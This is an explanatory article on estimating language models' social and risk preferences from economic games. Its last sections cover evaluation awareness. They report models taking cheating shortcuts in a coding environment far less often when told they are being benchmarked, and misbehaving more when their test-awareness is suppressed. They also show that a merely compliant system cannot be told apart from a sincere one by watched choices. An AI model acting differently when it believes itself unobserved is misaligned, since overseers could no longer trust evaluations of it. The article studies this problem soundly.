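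They then proved that under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the inferred values is at most proportional to the error in the choice rule. Roughly, the condition is that making an option more valuable to someone never makes them less likely to choose it. But the condition also requires any change in the weights to affect the choice probabilities, so it fails along the flat directions described earlier.

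Hong and colleagues cite *Human irrationality* (2021) as showing that an observer who knows how an agent is irrational can sometimes infer more from it than from a perfectly rational one. Inference is harder when the bias changes over time. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues studied agents that choose badly at first and improve with experience. They proved that an observer can infer such an agent's values under some assumptions about how it learns, but that no such guarantee is possible under others.

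### A model of values and habits together

Abels and colleagues designed the Preference-Behavior Model to estimate both the values of language models and their mistakes and habits. They had three language models play games of one to five rounds against a scripted partner, whose rule they disclosed. In each round, the model chose a whole number from 0 to 10, such as how many tokens to contribute to a shared pot. Its choices affected its own earnings, the partner's earnings and a separate environmental outcome, E.

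In the notation used here, their utility function is

U = (s·x + a·y − g·|x − y| + e·E)/10

where x and y are the two players' total earnings, g is a single penalty for any gap between them, and e is the weight on the environment. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens each player receives per round, sets the unit of utility. The weights satisfy s + a + |g| + e = 1.

This last condition keeps scale separate from precision, but it also affects how to read the estimates. A larger environmental weight leaves less for the others, so some of the apparent trade-off between motives comes from the condition itself. A model that puts a fifth of its weight on earnings also needs five times the precision to choose between payoffs as sharply as one that puts all its weight on earnings.

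The parameters' signs matter more for Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Abels and colleagues require s, a, e and the precision to be non-negative, which excludes the spiteful minimiser from the start. This also excludes ordinary spite, so a language model's preference for its partner to have less could appear only through the penalty on the gap.

Five further parameters describe how values become actions.

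| Parameter | What it does | Setting with no departure from ideal choice |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (1/τ) | Sets how strongly choices favour the better action | Very high |
| Discount factor (δ) | Reduces the weight of later rounds | 1 |
| One-step planning (ω) | Gives the chance of considering only the current round | 0 |
| Repetition bias (b) | Raises or lowers the chance of repeating the last action | 0 |
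| Lapse rate (ε) | Gives the chance of picking at random | 0 |

For each action, the method calculates two values. One includes the consequences in all remaining rounds, assuming the best possible play later, and the other includes only the current round. The softmax rule, adjusted for repetition, turns these into two probabilities, P_full and P_one, which combine as

P(action) = (1 − ε)·[(1 − ω)·P_full + ω·P_one] + ε/11

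Suppose a language model contributes nothing 5% of the time when it plans ahead and 90% of the time when it doesn't. If ω = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, it contributes nothing 28% of the time overall. An observer who assumed that the model always plans ahead would have to change their estimate of its values to explain the extra zeros.

Abels and colleagues avoid this by estimating everything together. With θ for the weights and ψ for the five behavioural parameters,

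P(θ, ψ | choices) ∝ P(choices | θ, ψ) · P(θ) · P(ψ)

They then average over ψ, so uncertainty about the model's habits carries over into the estimates of its values. Their priors favour competent choice, with means of 0.8 for the discount factor and 0.2 each for one-step planning and lapses. This resembles Shah and colleagues' assumption that the agent is close to optimal, although enough evidence can override these priors.

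### Two readings of a low contribution

A simplified game shows why the two parts are hard to separate. Suppose that for each token a chooser contributes now, every player receives 0.8 tokens in the next round. The table gives the change in utility that each of four choosers expects from contributing a token.

| Chooser | Looks ahead | Looks only at the current round |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly selfish (s = 0.9, a = 0.1) | −0.1 | −0.9 |
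| Generous (s = 0.5, a = 0.5) | +0.3 | −0.5 |

If all four choose consistently, only the generous chooser that looks ahead will contribute. A chooser that gives nothing may therefore be selfish, or generous but short-sighted.

An observer that overestimates a chooser's foresight will underestimate the chooser's altruism. Suppose the observer initially considers selfishness and generosity equally likely, then sees a zero contribution. If it assumes that all choosers look ahead, it will conclude that this one is certainly selfish. If it assumes that 80% look ahead, it will put the probability of selfishness at 83%, and if it assumes that half do, it will put it at 67%.

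An experiment can separate these two explanations by delivering the returns in the same round. Planning then no longer matters, and the generous chooser contributes whether or not it looks ahead. Abels and colleagues include one-round games, which work this way. They also repeat some scenarios ten times, which helps distinguish random variation from a consistent preference. Neither method helps with a habit that the observer's model leaves out.

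### Testing the behavioural part

Abels and colleagues tested whether the behavioural parameters were useful by fitting the model to three quarters of the scenarios in each game and predicting choices in the rest. They compared the full model with a version that estimated the weights but assumed perfect planning and almost no randomness. The reduced version's predictions were worse on all measures according to their results section, but only on most measures according to their discussion.

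The comparison is lenient toward the full model. The simpler version assumes an almost perfectly consistent chooser, which would almost never take any action but the best one, so measures that score probabilities penalize that version heavily for every departure. The simpler version also did worse at identifying the most likely action, which is more informative because that measure ignores the prediction's confidence. But the test removed all five parameters at once, and no reported comparison kept the fitted weights and ordinary softmax noise while dropping the rest. The improvement may therefore come mostly from allowing for noise, with little contribution from discounting, short planning or repetition.

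Even a clear gain in prediction would not show that the model had assigned each cause correctly, as Shah and colleagues' best predictor illustrates. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that "joint estimation does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making". They add that when a language model plays with unfamiliar partners, its mistaken expectations about them could look like preferences. They also don't claim that the models calculate utilities, since another kind of imperfect reasoning could produce the same pattern of choices.

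One source of outside evidence was the instructions the language models received about what to value, which could be compared with the estimates. Agreement supports the method, but disagreement is harder to interpret, because the language model may not have followed the instruction or may have misjudged the consequences of its choice, or the fitted model may have the wrong form.

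## What have these methods found in language models?

Unlike people, language models usually can't spend what they win in an allocation game, so an estimated self-interest weight can't mean quite the same thing for both.

### Whose payoff is it?

Experimenters disagree about whether to tell language models to imagine being paid. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 12 published studies that ran economic experiments on language models. Four described a hypothetical payment in the prompt, six did not, and two did so for only some tasks. Some models rejected the premise, replying that an AI language model cannot accept tokens as payment.

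In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) write that "LLMs don't actually want anything". In their view, training on human text and then on human feedback leaves models with behavioural tendencies that resemble preferences. If so, s measures how strongly a model favours whichever party the prompt calls "you", and it may describe a role that the prompt sets up rather than the model itself.

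Wang and colleagues had four models from 2024 and early 2025 divide 100 points between themselves and another agent, 25 times at varying exchange rates, much as Andreoni and Miller did with people. They scored each set of choices for consistency from 0 to 1, where 1 means that some utility function could have produced all of them. The models averaged between 0.97 and 1.00, while averages in comparable human experiments run from 0.86 to 0.97. Giving the models personas, such as an occupation, did not significantly change their consistency in these tasks or in similar ones about risk, but personas changed what the models chose in a separate set of games.

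A model with a persona was as consistent as one without. Consistency shows that a utility function can describe the choices, but not whether that function belongs to the model or to the persona. Some of the consistency may also have arisen because each model could see its earlier answers in the same conversation.

A better reason to treat the weights as real dispositions is that they can predict choices the observer has not seen. A memorised answer to one game should not help much in another with different rules, but a role can carry over just as a disposition can. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, used written instructions to make GPT-4o play games as people would. They point out that an instruction to offer between $6 and $9 might reproduce human behaviour in a $20 dictator game but makes no sense in a $5 one, whereas "you are self-interested but fair" could work in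 both.

Manning and Horton tested this idea with instructions that described different depths of strategic reasoning. They chose the instructions using a few existing games, then predicted how people would play 1,500 games drawn at random from 883,320 new ones. In the average game, GPT-4o gave people's choices 1.54 times as much probability with the instructions as without them. So if weights estimated in one game predict choices in another, the observer has found a pattern that generalises, but it could be a role that a different prompt would replace.

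### Even splits

Cook and colleagues gave dictator games to ten open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Most have between 7 and 27 billion parameters. Most of the ten divided the sum almost evenly, whereas a purely selfish player would have given nothing. When Cook and colleagues fitted Fehr and Schmidt's model to the choices, they estimated a stronger aversion to inequality than human experiments typically find.

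That conclusion depends on the model they fitted. As shown earlier, even splits can result from almost equal concern for both parties with a slight dislike of gaps, or from a strong dislike of being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt's model allows only the second explanation, so under it a consistent chooser that always splits evenly must have a guilt weight of at least 0.5, which is above the average of 0.45 that Blanco and colleagues found in people.

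Cook and colleagues suggest two further explanations. One is that developers train models to give answers that people approve of, and an even split looks fair. The other is that the models' answers may draw on published research about such experiments. Their written reasoning sometimes referred to results from game theory and behavioural economics. Cook and colleagues did not try to separate the influence of this research from that of the models' preferences.

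The even splits were also easy to disturb. When Cook and colleagues disguised the social setting, for example by presenting the decision as a currency exchange, the models tended to keep more for themselves. Switching from the first person to the third and applying control vectors, which directly alter a model's internal activity, also changed the allocations systematically. Personas had less effect.

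These shifts could occur even if the weights are stable. If a model interprets the task as a currency exchange, there may be no recipient for a constant altruism weight to apply to. A third-person description may also leave out the "you" that the self-interest weight applies to. The shifts are evidence against stable weights only if the model interpreted each version as giving the same amounts to the same parties and still chose differently.

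### Generous in one task, selfish in another

Abels and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a language model's social-preference weights carry over from simple choices to games. They studied three open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters each: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8.

The simple choices came from 15 elicitation instruments with a total of 220 menus. Ten were established instruments, including Bruhin and colleagues' binary dictator games and Murphy and colleagues' scales of joint payoffs. Abels and colleagues designed the other five. In some menus, the model chose how to divide tokens between itself and a passive recipient, and in others it chose between tokens for itself and support for an environmental cause.

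In the three games, the model and a scripted partner each received ten tokens per round.

| Game | What the model chooses | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods game | How many tokens to contribute | Each token returns between 0.53 and 0.98 tokens to the contributor, and an amount in the same range to the partner |
| Collective-risk dilemma | How many tokens to contribute | If joint contributions miss a threshold, both players risk losing a quarter or more of what they kept |
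| Common-pool resource dilemma | How much effort to put into using a shared resource | More total effort lowers the return on each unit and can exhaust the resource |

Abels and colleagues drew 500 random scenarios for each game, then ran 100 of them ten times each and the other 400 once. They did this for each model under 25 conditions, 24 with instructions about what to value and one without, for about 315,000 plays in all.

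Their estimates are easiest to compare as an altruism share, a/(s + a), the fraction of the total weight on payoffs that goes to the other party. Without instructions, all three models had an altruism share of about one half in the elicitation tasks. In all three games, the share was close to zero for every model. The weight on the environment was also high in the elicitation tasks and lower in the games.

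The difference in altruism implies very different behaviour. Suppose a token contributed to the public good returns 0.6 tokens to each player, so the contributor loses 0.4 and the partner gains 0.6. When the environment is not at stake, a consistent chooser contributes all ten tokens if its altruism share is above 0.4 and none if it is below.

Poor planning could make a generous model look selfish in a long game, so Abels and colleagues also analyzed the final rounds alone, where there is nothing left to plan for. They predicted each model's last choice from the weights and noise estimated in the elicitation tasks. In all nine combinations of model and game, the model earned more for itself than predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept high payoffs and left their partners with low ones.

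Partners did better in the other two games, but selfish play can explain that. For example, a collective-risk game might have a threshold of 5 tokens, a partner who contributes nothing, and a 50% chance that each player loses 75% of what they kept if the threshold is missed. A player who contributes nothing can expect to finish the round with 6.25 tokens, while one who covers the threshold alone finishes with 5. A selfish player therefore keeps everything, but a player who values both players' tokens equally contributes, because this raises the expected total from 12.5 to 15. If the risk rises to 90%, a player who keeps everything can expect only 3.25 tokens, so even a selfish player contributes. A contribution is therefore evidence of altruism only in scenarios like the first, where a selfish player would keep everything.

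Inequality weights were near zero in both the elicitation tasks and the games, which seems to contradict Cook and colleagues' results, but the models in the two studies may have behaved similarly. In the elicitation tasks, the models gave both payoffs about equal weight, so even a very small dislike of unequal payoffs would make them split a fixed sum evenly. Under Cook and colleagues' method, those splits would indicate strong inequality aversion. The two studies tested different models, so this is only a possible explanation.

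The contrast between tasks and games can also be explained in more than one way. Some scripted partners in the games contributed nothing, regardless of what the model did. A chooser might care about a passive recipient but not about a partner like that. Charness and Rabin's model similarly allows goodwill to depend on how the other party behaves. The environmental outcomes also differed. In the elicitation tasks, tokens went to a non-profit organisation or paid for retiring EU emission permits, while in the games the environmental outcome was a score in experimental units. A language model could reasonably value the two differently.

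So the models may have stable preferences that depend on who the other party is and what is at stake, but the fitted utility function includes neither factor. An altruism weight of one half estimated from dictator games then describes how the model treats passive recipients, but would badly mispredict how the same model treats a partner in a public goods game.

### When the prompt sets the values

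In the other 24 conditions, the prompt included a profile describing what the model should value. One profile told the model to care only about its own payoff, another told it to give equal consideration to both payoffs, and others told it to want more equality, more inequality or a better environment, alone or in combination. Abels and colleagues assigned target weights to 23 of the profiles, leaving out the one that told the model to be indifferent to everything.

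The estimates followed the targets closely, with correlations of 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. Some of the average estimates differed from the targets.

| Weight | Target | Average estimate in games | Average estimate in elicitation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism share | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
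| Altruism share | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Total weight on payoffs | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Total weight on payoffs | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Total weight on payoffs | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Total weight on payoffs | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |
| Penalty on the gap | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Penalty on the gap | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Weight on the environment | 0 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Weight on the environment | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

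The estimates are far apart for extreme targets but close together for intermediate ones. In the games, targets of a third and a half for the total weight on payoffs produced almost the same estimate. A high correlation can hide this, since the four game averages for that weight still correlate with their targets at 0.99.

Some of the blurring may come from translating numbers into words. One profile gives half its weight to its own payoff and half to equality, and the instruction describes someone who cares deeply about both and wants to balance them. But in the utility function, when this chooser is ahead, another token for itself adds 0.5 for the payoff and subtracts 0.5 for the wider gap, so it gains nothing, while another token for its partner adds 0.5. Few readers would guess that from the instruction, so a model could follow the instruction sensibly and still not match the profile.

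Profiles with a target weight of zero for the environment generally did not mention it, and models given these profiles still placed an average weight of 0.21 on the environment in the elicitation tasks. Without instructions, the models had given it a high weight in those tasks, so they were probably falling back on their default.

Noise alone did not explain why the fitted weights differed from the instructed weights. The fitted weights better predicted choices in scenarios that Abels and colleagues had held back, even when the researchers re-estimated the noise and habits to suit the instructed weights.

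Abels and colleagues then fitted their model to one game and used it, unchanged, to predict choices in another. They compared it with an ideal planner that was given the instructed weights. The transferred model matched or beat the planner's accuracy in most cases, including every prediction of the collective-risk dilemma. It also gave higher probability to the choices the language models made, but the planner is easy to beat on this measure because it gives almost no probability to mistakes. The model transferred less well from the common-pool dilemma to the public goods game, where it predicted the overall outcomes less accurately than the planner did for all three language models.

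These results support the use of such estimates, but they don't settle whether the estimates describe a role. The prompts for both games contained the same instruction, which could account for much of the agreement between them. Only three models were tested without instructions, too few to test whether a model that is more altruistic in one game is also more altruistic in another. The best evidence for a default disposition is that the altruism share stayed close to zero in all nine uninstructed combinations of model and game. However, each game had only one written description, and another wording might have given a different value.

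### Reading utilities from probabilities

Estimating how likely a person is to choose each option takes many repeated choices, but one run of an open-weight language model can be enough. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, made models answer with a single letter, A or B. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax rule. At a sampling temperature of 1, the score for A minus the score for B equals ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of answering A rather than B. An observer who saw only the model's choices would need unlimited repetitions to learn this quantity exactly.

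This precision is not in itself evidence that the model has a utility function, because language models use the softmax rule to turn scores into token probabilities whatever causes the scores. An observer has to test whether the score differences depend on the options in the way a single utility function predicts.

Buchanan and Foster tested this for attitudes to risk, so their numbers say nothing about altruism, but the method would work equally well for allocations. They offered 12 models pairs of investments, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in percent. They fitted

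U = μ − r·(μ² + σ²)

where r measures risk aversion. For the seven open-weight models they read the scores directly from 680 pairs, each shown in both orders. For the five proprietary models they used 400 pairs and repeated each question 20 times.

Every model was risk-averse, with r between about 0.003 and 0.011. These differences are large enough to change which investment a model prefers. A chooser with r below 0.0064 prefers a 12% return with a standard deviation of 35% to a 6% return with a standard deviation of 20%. Qwen3 8B's r is below this threshold, and Ministral 3 8B's is above it.

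The utility function explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' scores on the pairs Buchanan and Foster selected, which made r easy to estimate, but only 48% to 71% on pairs drawn at random. The estimates of r changed little, so the function captures the general direction of these preferences but misses much of the detail.

Buchanan and Foster also tested parameter recovery on a real language model by training Llama 3.1 8B to have a chosen level of risk aversion and then estimating it. For targets of 0.0001 and 0.0045, the estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456. They state that both targets lie within the 95% confidence intervals, but each estimate is more than three of their reported standard errors from its target. The errors are still small for practical purposes, so the method can recover a known utility function when a language model follows one.

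### Order, format and wording

Most of the models strongly favored one position. When Buchanan and Foster offered the same investment as both A and B, GPT-4o, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4 almost always picked the same letter. Llama 3.1 8B came closest to an even split, at roughly 58% to 42%.

The pull had much less effect when the options differed. Buchanan and Foster showed the open-weight models each pair of investments in both orders and counted how often a model picked the same position both times, regardless of which investment was there. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one investment was better on both return and risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons that traded return against risk, and in 42% of those where the fitted utilities were about equal.

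This is a reason not to measure preferences by asking only once, but it isn't evidence against stable preferences, because asking in both orders cancels the pull, as described earlier. Asking the model to reason first doesn't replace asking in both orders. In Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning raised the average pull towards the first option from 0.17 to 2.63 in log-odds. If the two options were equally good, that would raise the chance of picking the first from 54% to 93%.

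The effect of a third option is harder to dismiss. Under the softmax rule, adding an option that is worse than both A and B should leave the odds between A and B unchanged. In Gemma 4, it typically changed those odds by a factor of about fifteen, and no model passed the test perfectly. Binary dictator games avoid the problem because they offer only two options, but several of Abels and colleagues' elicitation instruments offer nine or more. Their estimates from those menus assume that extra options don't affect the odds between the others.

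Answer format can also matter. Wang and colleagues found that listing the possible answers, instead of letting the model write its own, significantly changed all four models' choices in about half of their behavioural games. As described earlier, Mahajan and colleagues found that offering a neutral answer can greatly change how well stated and revealed values agree. This is a milder problem, because a model with no preference can be stable and still look inconsistent when it can't answer neutrally.

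The strongest evidence against stable parameters, at least for some models, comes from changing the wording. Buchanan and Foster described the same investments in their original sentences, in a compact table and in reworded sentences. The table below shows the estimated r for five of the open-weight models.

| Model | Original | Compact table | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |
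| Qwen3 8B | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |

With the compact table, Llama 3.1 8B went from the second most risk-averse of the seven open-weight models to the least risk-averse. Sampling error cannot explain this, because the standard errors are at most 0.0004. Averaging solves the problem for option order because there are only two orders, but an average over wordings depends on which wordings the observer thought of.

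Llama 3.1 8B, then, seems to have no single level of risk aversion. The estimates for Gemma 4 and Qwen3 8B varied much less, which suggests that stability depends on the model and has to be checked for each one. We can't tell from these figures how stable an altruism weight would be. Abels and colleagues did not vary the wording of their games, and the shifts that Cook and colleagues found may reflect a change in how the model interpreted the task.

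### Preferences as incentives

A person who prefers one reward to another will usually work harder for it. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* tests whether the same is true of language models. The experimenters first needed tasks on which a model could do better by trying harder. Standard tests of science, mathematics and programming didn't qualify, because a forceful instruction to do well left the scores unchanged, apparently because the models were already doing their best. The same kind of instruction did improve persuasive essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese, as judged by a panel of language models. The experimenters then had recent models choose between pairs of outcomes. These choices showed coherent preferences, and the experimenters could use the writing tasks to test whether the preferred outcomes worked as incentives.

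Zhou and Ackerman's *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which Abels and colleagues cite, gives a negative answer to this kind of question in its title. Preferences that fail in this way could still be stable. A model could rank the same outcomes the same way every time and still write no better when offered its top choice, perhaps because it doesn't expect to receive anything.

If a language model's preferences don't work as incentives, its self-interest weight, s, predicts only which allocation it will pick when prompted to choose. A person's s is also a guide to how much effort they will make for a larger payoff.

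## Do choices still reveal preferences when the chooser knows it is watched?

An observer learns only from the choices it sees, and a chooser that expects to be watched may choose differently. Economists encountered this problem in people long before language models were given dictator games. In these games, people give away about 28% of the money on average, according to a meta-study cited in *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), and anonymity is one of the factors that affect how much they give. Giving was much lower in the two double-blind experiments mentioned earlier.

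### Being fair and looking fair

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, used a binary dictator game in which the chooser could take $6 and give the other person $1, or give each of them $5. About 74% chose the equal split. In the four-weight formula, a consistent chooser picks the equal split only if 4a + 5β is greater than s, so an observer would conclude that most of these people valued the other person's payoff or disliked being ahead.

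In another version, choosers could see that one option paid them $6 and the other $5, but not which option paid the recipient $1 and which paid $5. The two arrangements were equally likely, and choosers could find out which applied with one free click. About 44% did not click. When the hidden payoffs matched the original ones, only about 38% of choosers took the equal allocation. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also titled *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the finding with a double-blind experiment designed to exclude other explanations.

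People who put fixed weights on their own and others' payoffs have no reason to avoid clicking to see what the other person would get. Someone who would take (5, 5) over (6, 1) does better by looking, since half the time the $6 option is best for both people. Random error could still explain some of the failures to click. A softmax chooser who takes (5, 5) 74% of the time values it about 1.05τ more than (6, 1). Looking changes the best choice only half the time, so its expected gain is half that amount, and the same rule predicts that 37% of such choosers would not click.

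Noise is a weaker explanation for the results of the version in which two people chose together. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) reports that the recipient lost out only if both choosers picked the selfish option, so nobody could single out either one for blame. The selfish option became the more popular one. Because each choice affected the outcome less often, a noisy but fair-minded chooser would pick more randomly, but would not come to favour the selfish option. Dana and colleagues concluded that many people choose fairly mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others.

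Andreoni and Bernheim tested the wish to look fair more directly in their 2009 paper *Social Image and the 50–50 Norm*. Subjects divided $20 with a partner, but a random device sometimes overrode their decision and gave the partner nothing. Both knew how likely an override was. The partner saw the amount but not whether the subject had chosen it. When overrides were more likely, fewer subjects split the money equally and more gave nothing.

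The device made it harder for partners to infer that a subject was selfish. Suppose a partner thinks that half of all subjects would give nothing and half would split equally. Without the device, a partner who receives nothing knows that the subject was selfish. If the device intervenes 75% of the time and gives nothing, receiving nothing raises the probability of selfishness only from 50% to 57%. In another version, the device gave the partner $1, and subjects' choices clustered at $1 instead of zero. This shift is difficult to explain by any fixed concern for the partner's payoff, but easy to explain if subjects were choosing the amount that the partner could attribute to the device.

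### Adding an option to take

Changing the available options can affect choices as much as changing the audience. In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) gave every participant $5 and each dictator another $5. In the standard version, dictators could give away any part of the extra $5. In other versions they could also take money from the recipient, and in one of these, both people had first earned their money by sorting mail for half an hour.

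| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave something | Average transfer to the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | $0.33 |
| Give or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | −$2.48 |
| Give or take up to $5 of earned money | 47 | 6% | −$1.00 |

A consistent person who prefers giving $2 to giving nothing should still prefer it when taking $1 is also possible, yet the share of givers halved. A softmax rule with fixed weights can't fully explain the results either, because under it a new option can't make any old option more popular. List's averages imply that about ten of the 46 dictators took the dollar, which leaves about 20, or 43%, who neither gave nor took, compared with 29% who gave nothing in the standard game. The groups were small, so part of that rise could be chance, but List found the drop in giving statistically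 significant.

An experiment by Nicholas Bardsley, published in 2008, had already shown the same weakness. In the treatment closest to List's, dictators could give up to seven units or take up to two, and the option to take made them less willing to give. Being able to opt out of the game can have a similar effect. According to a review, *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022), a significant number of people prefer giving to keeping in the standard game but prefer the reverse once they can opt out.

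The last two rows of List's table are the hardest to explain with any utility function defined over payoffs. Dictators in both versions chose from the same possible values of x and y, so fixed weights predict the same choices. But when people had earned the money, 66% left it where it was, and the average amount taken fell by more than half. An observer who fitted the four weights to each version separately would report different levels of concern for the recipient.

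List interprets this to mean that people infer from the menu which social norm applies. Giving nothing is the most selfish option in the standard game but the midpoint in the symmetric version. He acknowledges that his treatments can't identify the mechanism. They also don't show that the concern for others is fake, because many dictators who could have taken everything left some money behind. They do show that a positive gift isn't a direct measurement of a, since the same person might have given nothing from a slightly longer menu.

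### When watched choices carry no information

We can model the effect of an audience as one more term in the utility function. Suppose a chooser that expects an audience gains extra utility v from each unit the other party receives, because generosity looks good. Its utility is then s·x + (a + v)·y, minus the usual penalties for inequality, so a and v affect its choices only through their sum.

Suppose a sincere chooser has a = 0.5 and v = 0, a merely compliant one has a = 0 and v = 0.5, and both have s = 1, τ = 1 and no envy or guilt. With an audience, they have the same choice probabilities in every game. For example, each takes (3, 5) over (4, 2) 62% of the time. Without an audience, the sincere chooser's rate stays at 62%, while the compliant chooser's falls to 27%. An AI system that deliberately hid its aims would be a compliant chooser, but so would one that had only learned to give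 answers people approve of.

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply here in the form of odds:

odds of compliance after a choice = odds before × P(choice | compliant) / P(choice | sincere)

When both choosers make every watched choice with equal probability, the fraction is always 1 and the observer's belief never changes. An observer who starts with a 10% belief that the chooser is merely compliant has odds of 1:9, and those odds are the same after 50 generous choices or 50,000. So a and v are structurally non-identifiable as long as the chooser always expects to be watched. An observer whose model omits v won't notice the problem and will report a = 0.5 with growing confidence.

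Even a small difference in behaviour can help an observer distinguish sincere choosers from compliant ones, given enough choices. If sincere choosers are generous 95% of the time and compliant ones 90%, each generous choice multiplies the odds of compliance by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. One generous choice is weak evidence, but 50 in a row multiply the odds by about 0.067. Starting odds of 1:9 would fall to about 1:134, a probability of 0.7%.

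A sincere chooser has only an 8% chance of producing such a perfect record. Each selfish choice doubles the odds of compliance (0.10/0.05 = 2), so a few of them undo most of the progress made in lowering those odds.

| Generous choices out of 50 | Odds of compliance | Probability of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1:134 | 0.7% |
| 48 | 1:30 | 3% |
| 47 | 1:14 | 7% |
| 45 | 1:3.2 | 24% |

These results also depend on how compliant choosers are assumed to behave. If they chose generously more often than sincere ones, say 98% of the time, 50 generous choices in a row would raise the probability of compliance from 10% to 34%. The same record can therefore raise or lower the probability of sincerity, depending on the assumed rates. The observer can't infer those rates from the choices unless it already knows whether some of the choosers are sincere.

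If the system always expected to be watched, it would not matter whether its generosity depended on that expectation, because a compliant system would be as generous in use as in testing. It matters when the system sometimes expects not to be watched, whether or not anyone is actually watching.

### How often language models suspect a test

An AI system shows evaluation awareness when it recognises or suspects that it is being tested. This is common in recent models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

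If that rate held in allocation games, an observer who collected 50 choices would have only about two in which the model did not raise the possibility that it was being tested. AISI's tests were not allocation games, but a bare choice between (3, 5) and (4, 2) probably looks at least as much like an experiment.

Those two choices would not be a safe sample of unwatched behaviour either, because a model can suspect a test without saying so. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the language model Beam mentions being tested during safety evaluations with how often it does so in ordinary use. The report warns that the lack of such a mention is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

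A test can still be informative when the model often suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task itself from suspicion caused by the test environment. If the task causes the suspicion and the model meets similar tasks in ordinary use, it will probably be just as suspicious there, so the test remains a reasonable guide to its behavior. Clues that appear only in the test, such as artificial instructions or an unnamed recipient, are a greater concern.

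### Whether suspicion changes what they do

The 96% figure measures how often a model considered the possibility of a test, so it is good evidence about whether the chooser expects an audience. It doesn't measure whether considering a test changed any choice, so it can't be used to estimate v, which could be zero.

Developers don't always report how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the LessWrong writer cheema makes this complaint about the documentation for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic judged from the model's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped some substantive choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But according to cheema, the company gave little or no estimate of the size or even the direction of the resulting change in behaviour.

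To measure how awareness of being watched changes a model's choices, an experimenter has to vary that awareness and keep the task the same. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this with a coding environment built to tempt models into cheating. In some runs, the prompt began with the extra line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

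| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

An observer who saw the models only with the extra line would underestimate Fable 5.2's rate of cheating by a factor of about five but would be nearly right about Fable 5.1's. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice tried only one change to the prompt, the one that had seemed most telling in earlier tests. Still, it suggests that the effect of an audience can change sharply between two versions of one model, so an estimate of v for the older version would be a poor guide to the newer one.

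*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, whereas they should have done better there if models behaved well to please evaluators.

Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation produced no significant change. Telling models the evaluation's purpose did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving success rates in opposite directions. The models with the largest gaps between evaluation and real use were also those whose outputs most often misstated the test's purpose. This may help to explain peralice's result, because the added line also described the test as measuring behaviour, which hints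 that something other than the score might count.

In an allocation game, v therefore depends on what the model thinks the observer wants. The dictator game is a famous test of fairness, but a model could also take a list of payoffs for a test of shrewd decision-making. Suppose a model acts as if its altruism weight a were 0.5 when it thinks the game tests fairness, and 0 when it thinks the game tests how well it maximises its own score. If it makes each guess half the time, it will take (3, 5) over (4, 2) in 45% of games. A softmax observer would then infer an altruism weight of 0.26, which the model never acts on.

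Experimenters can also change a model's awareness of being tested by altering its internal activity. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) lowered the rate at which the open-weight model QwQ showed awareness of a test from 17.7% to 0.8%, or raised it to 57.9%. Safety-relevant behaviour also changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models, according to the summary of that work in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker explains that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests less and misbehave more.

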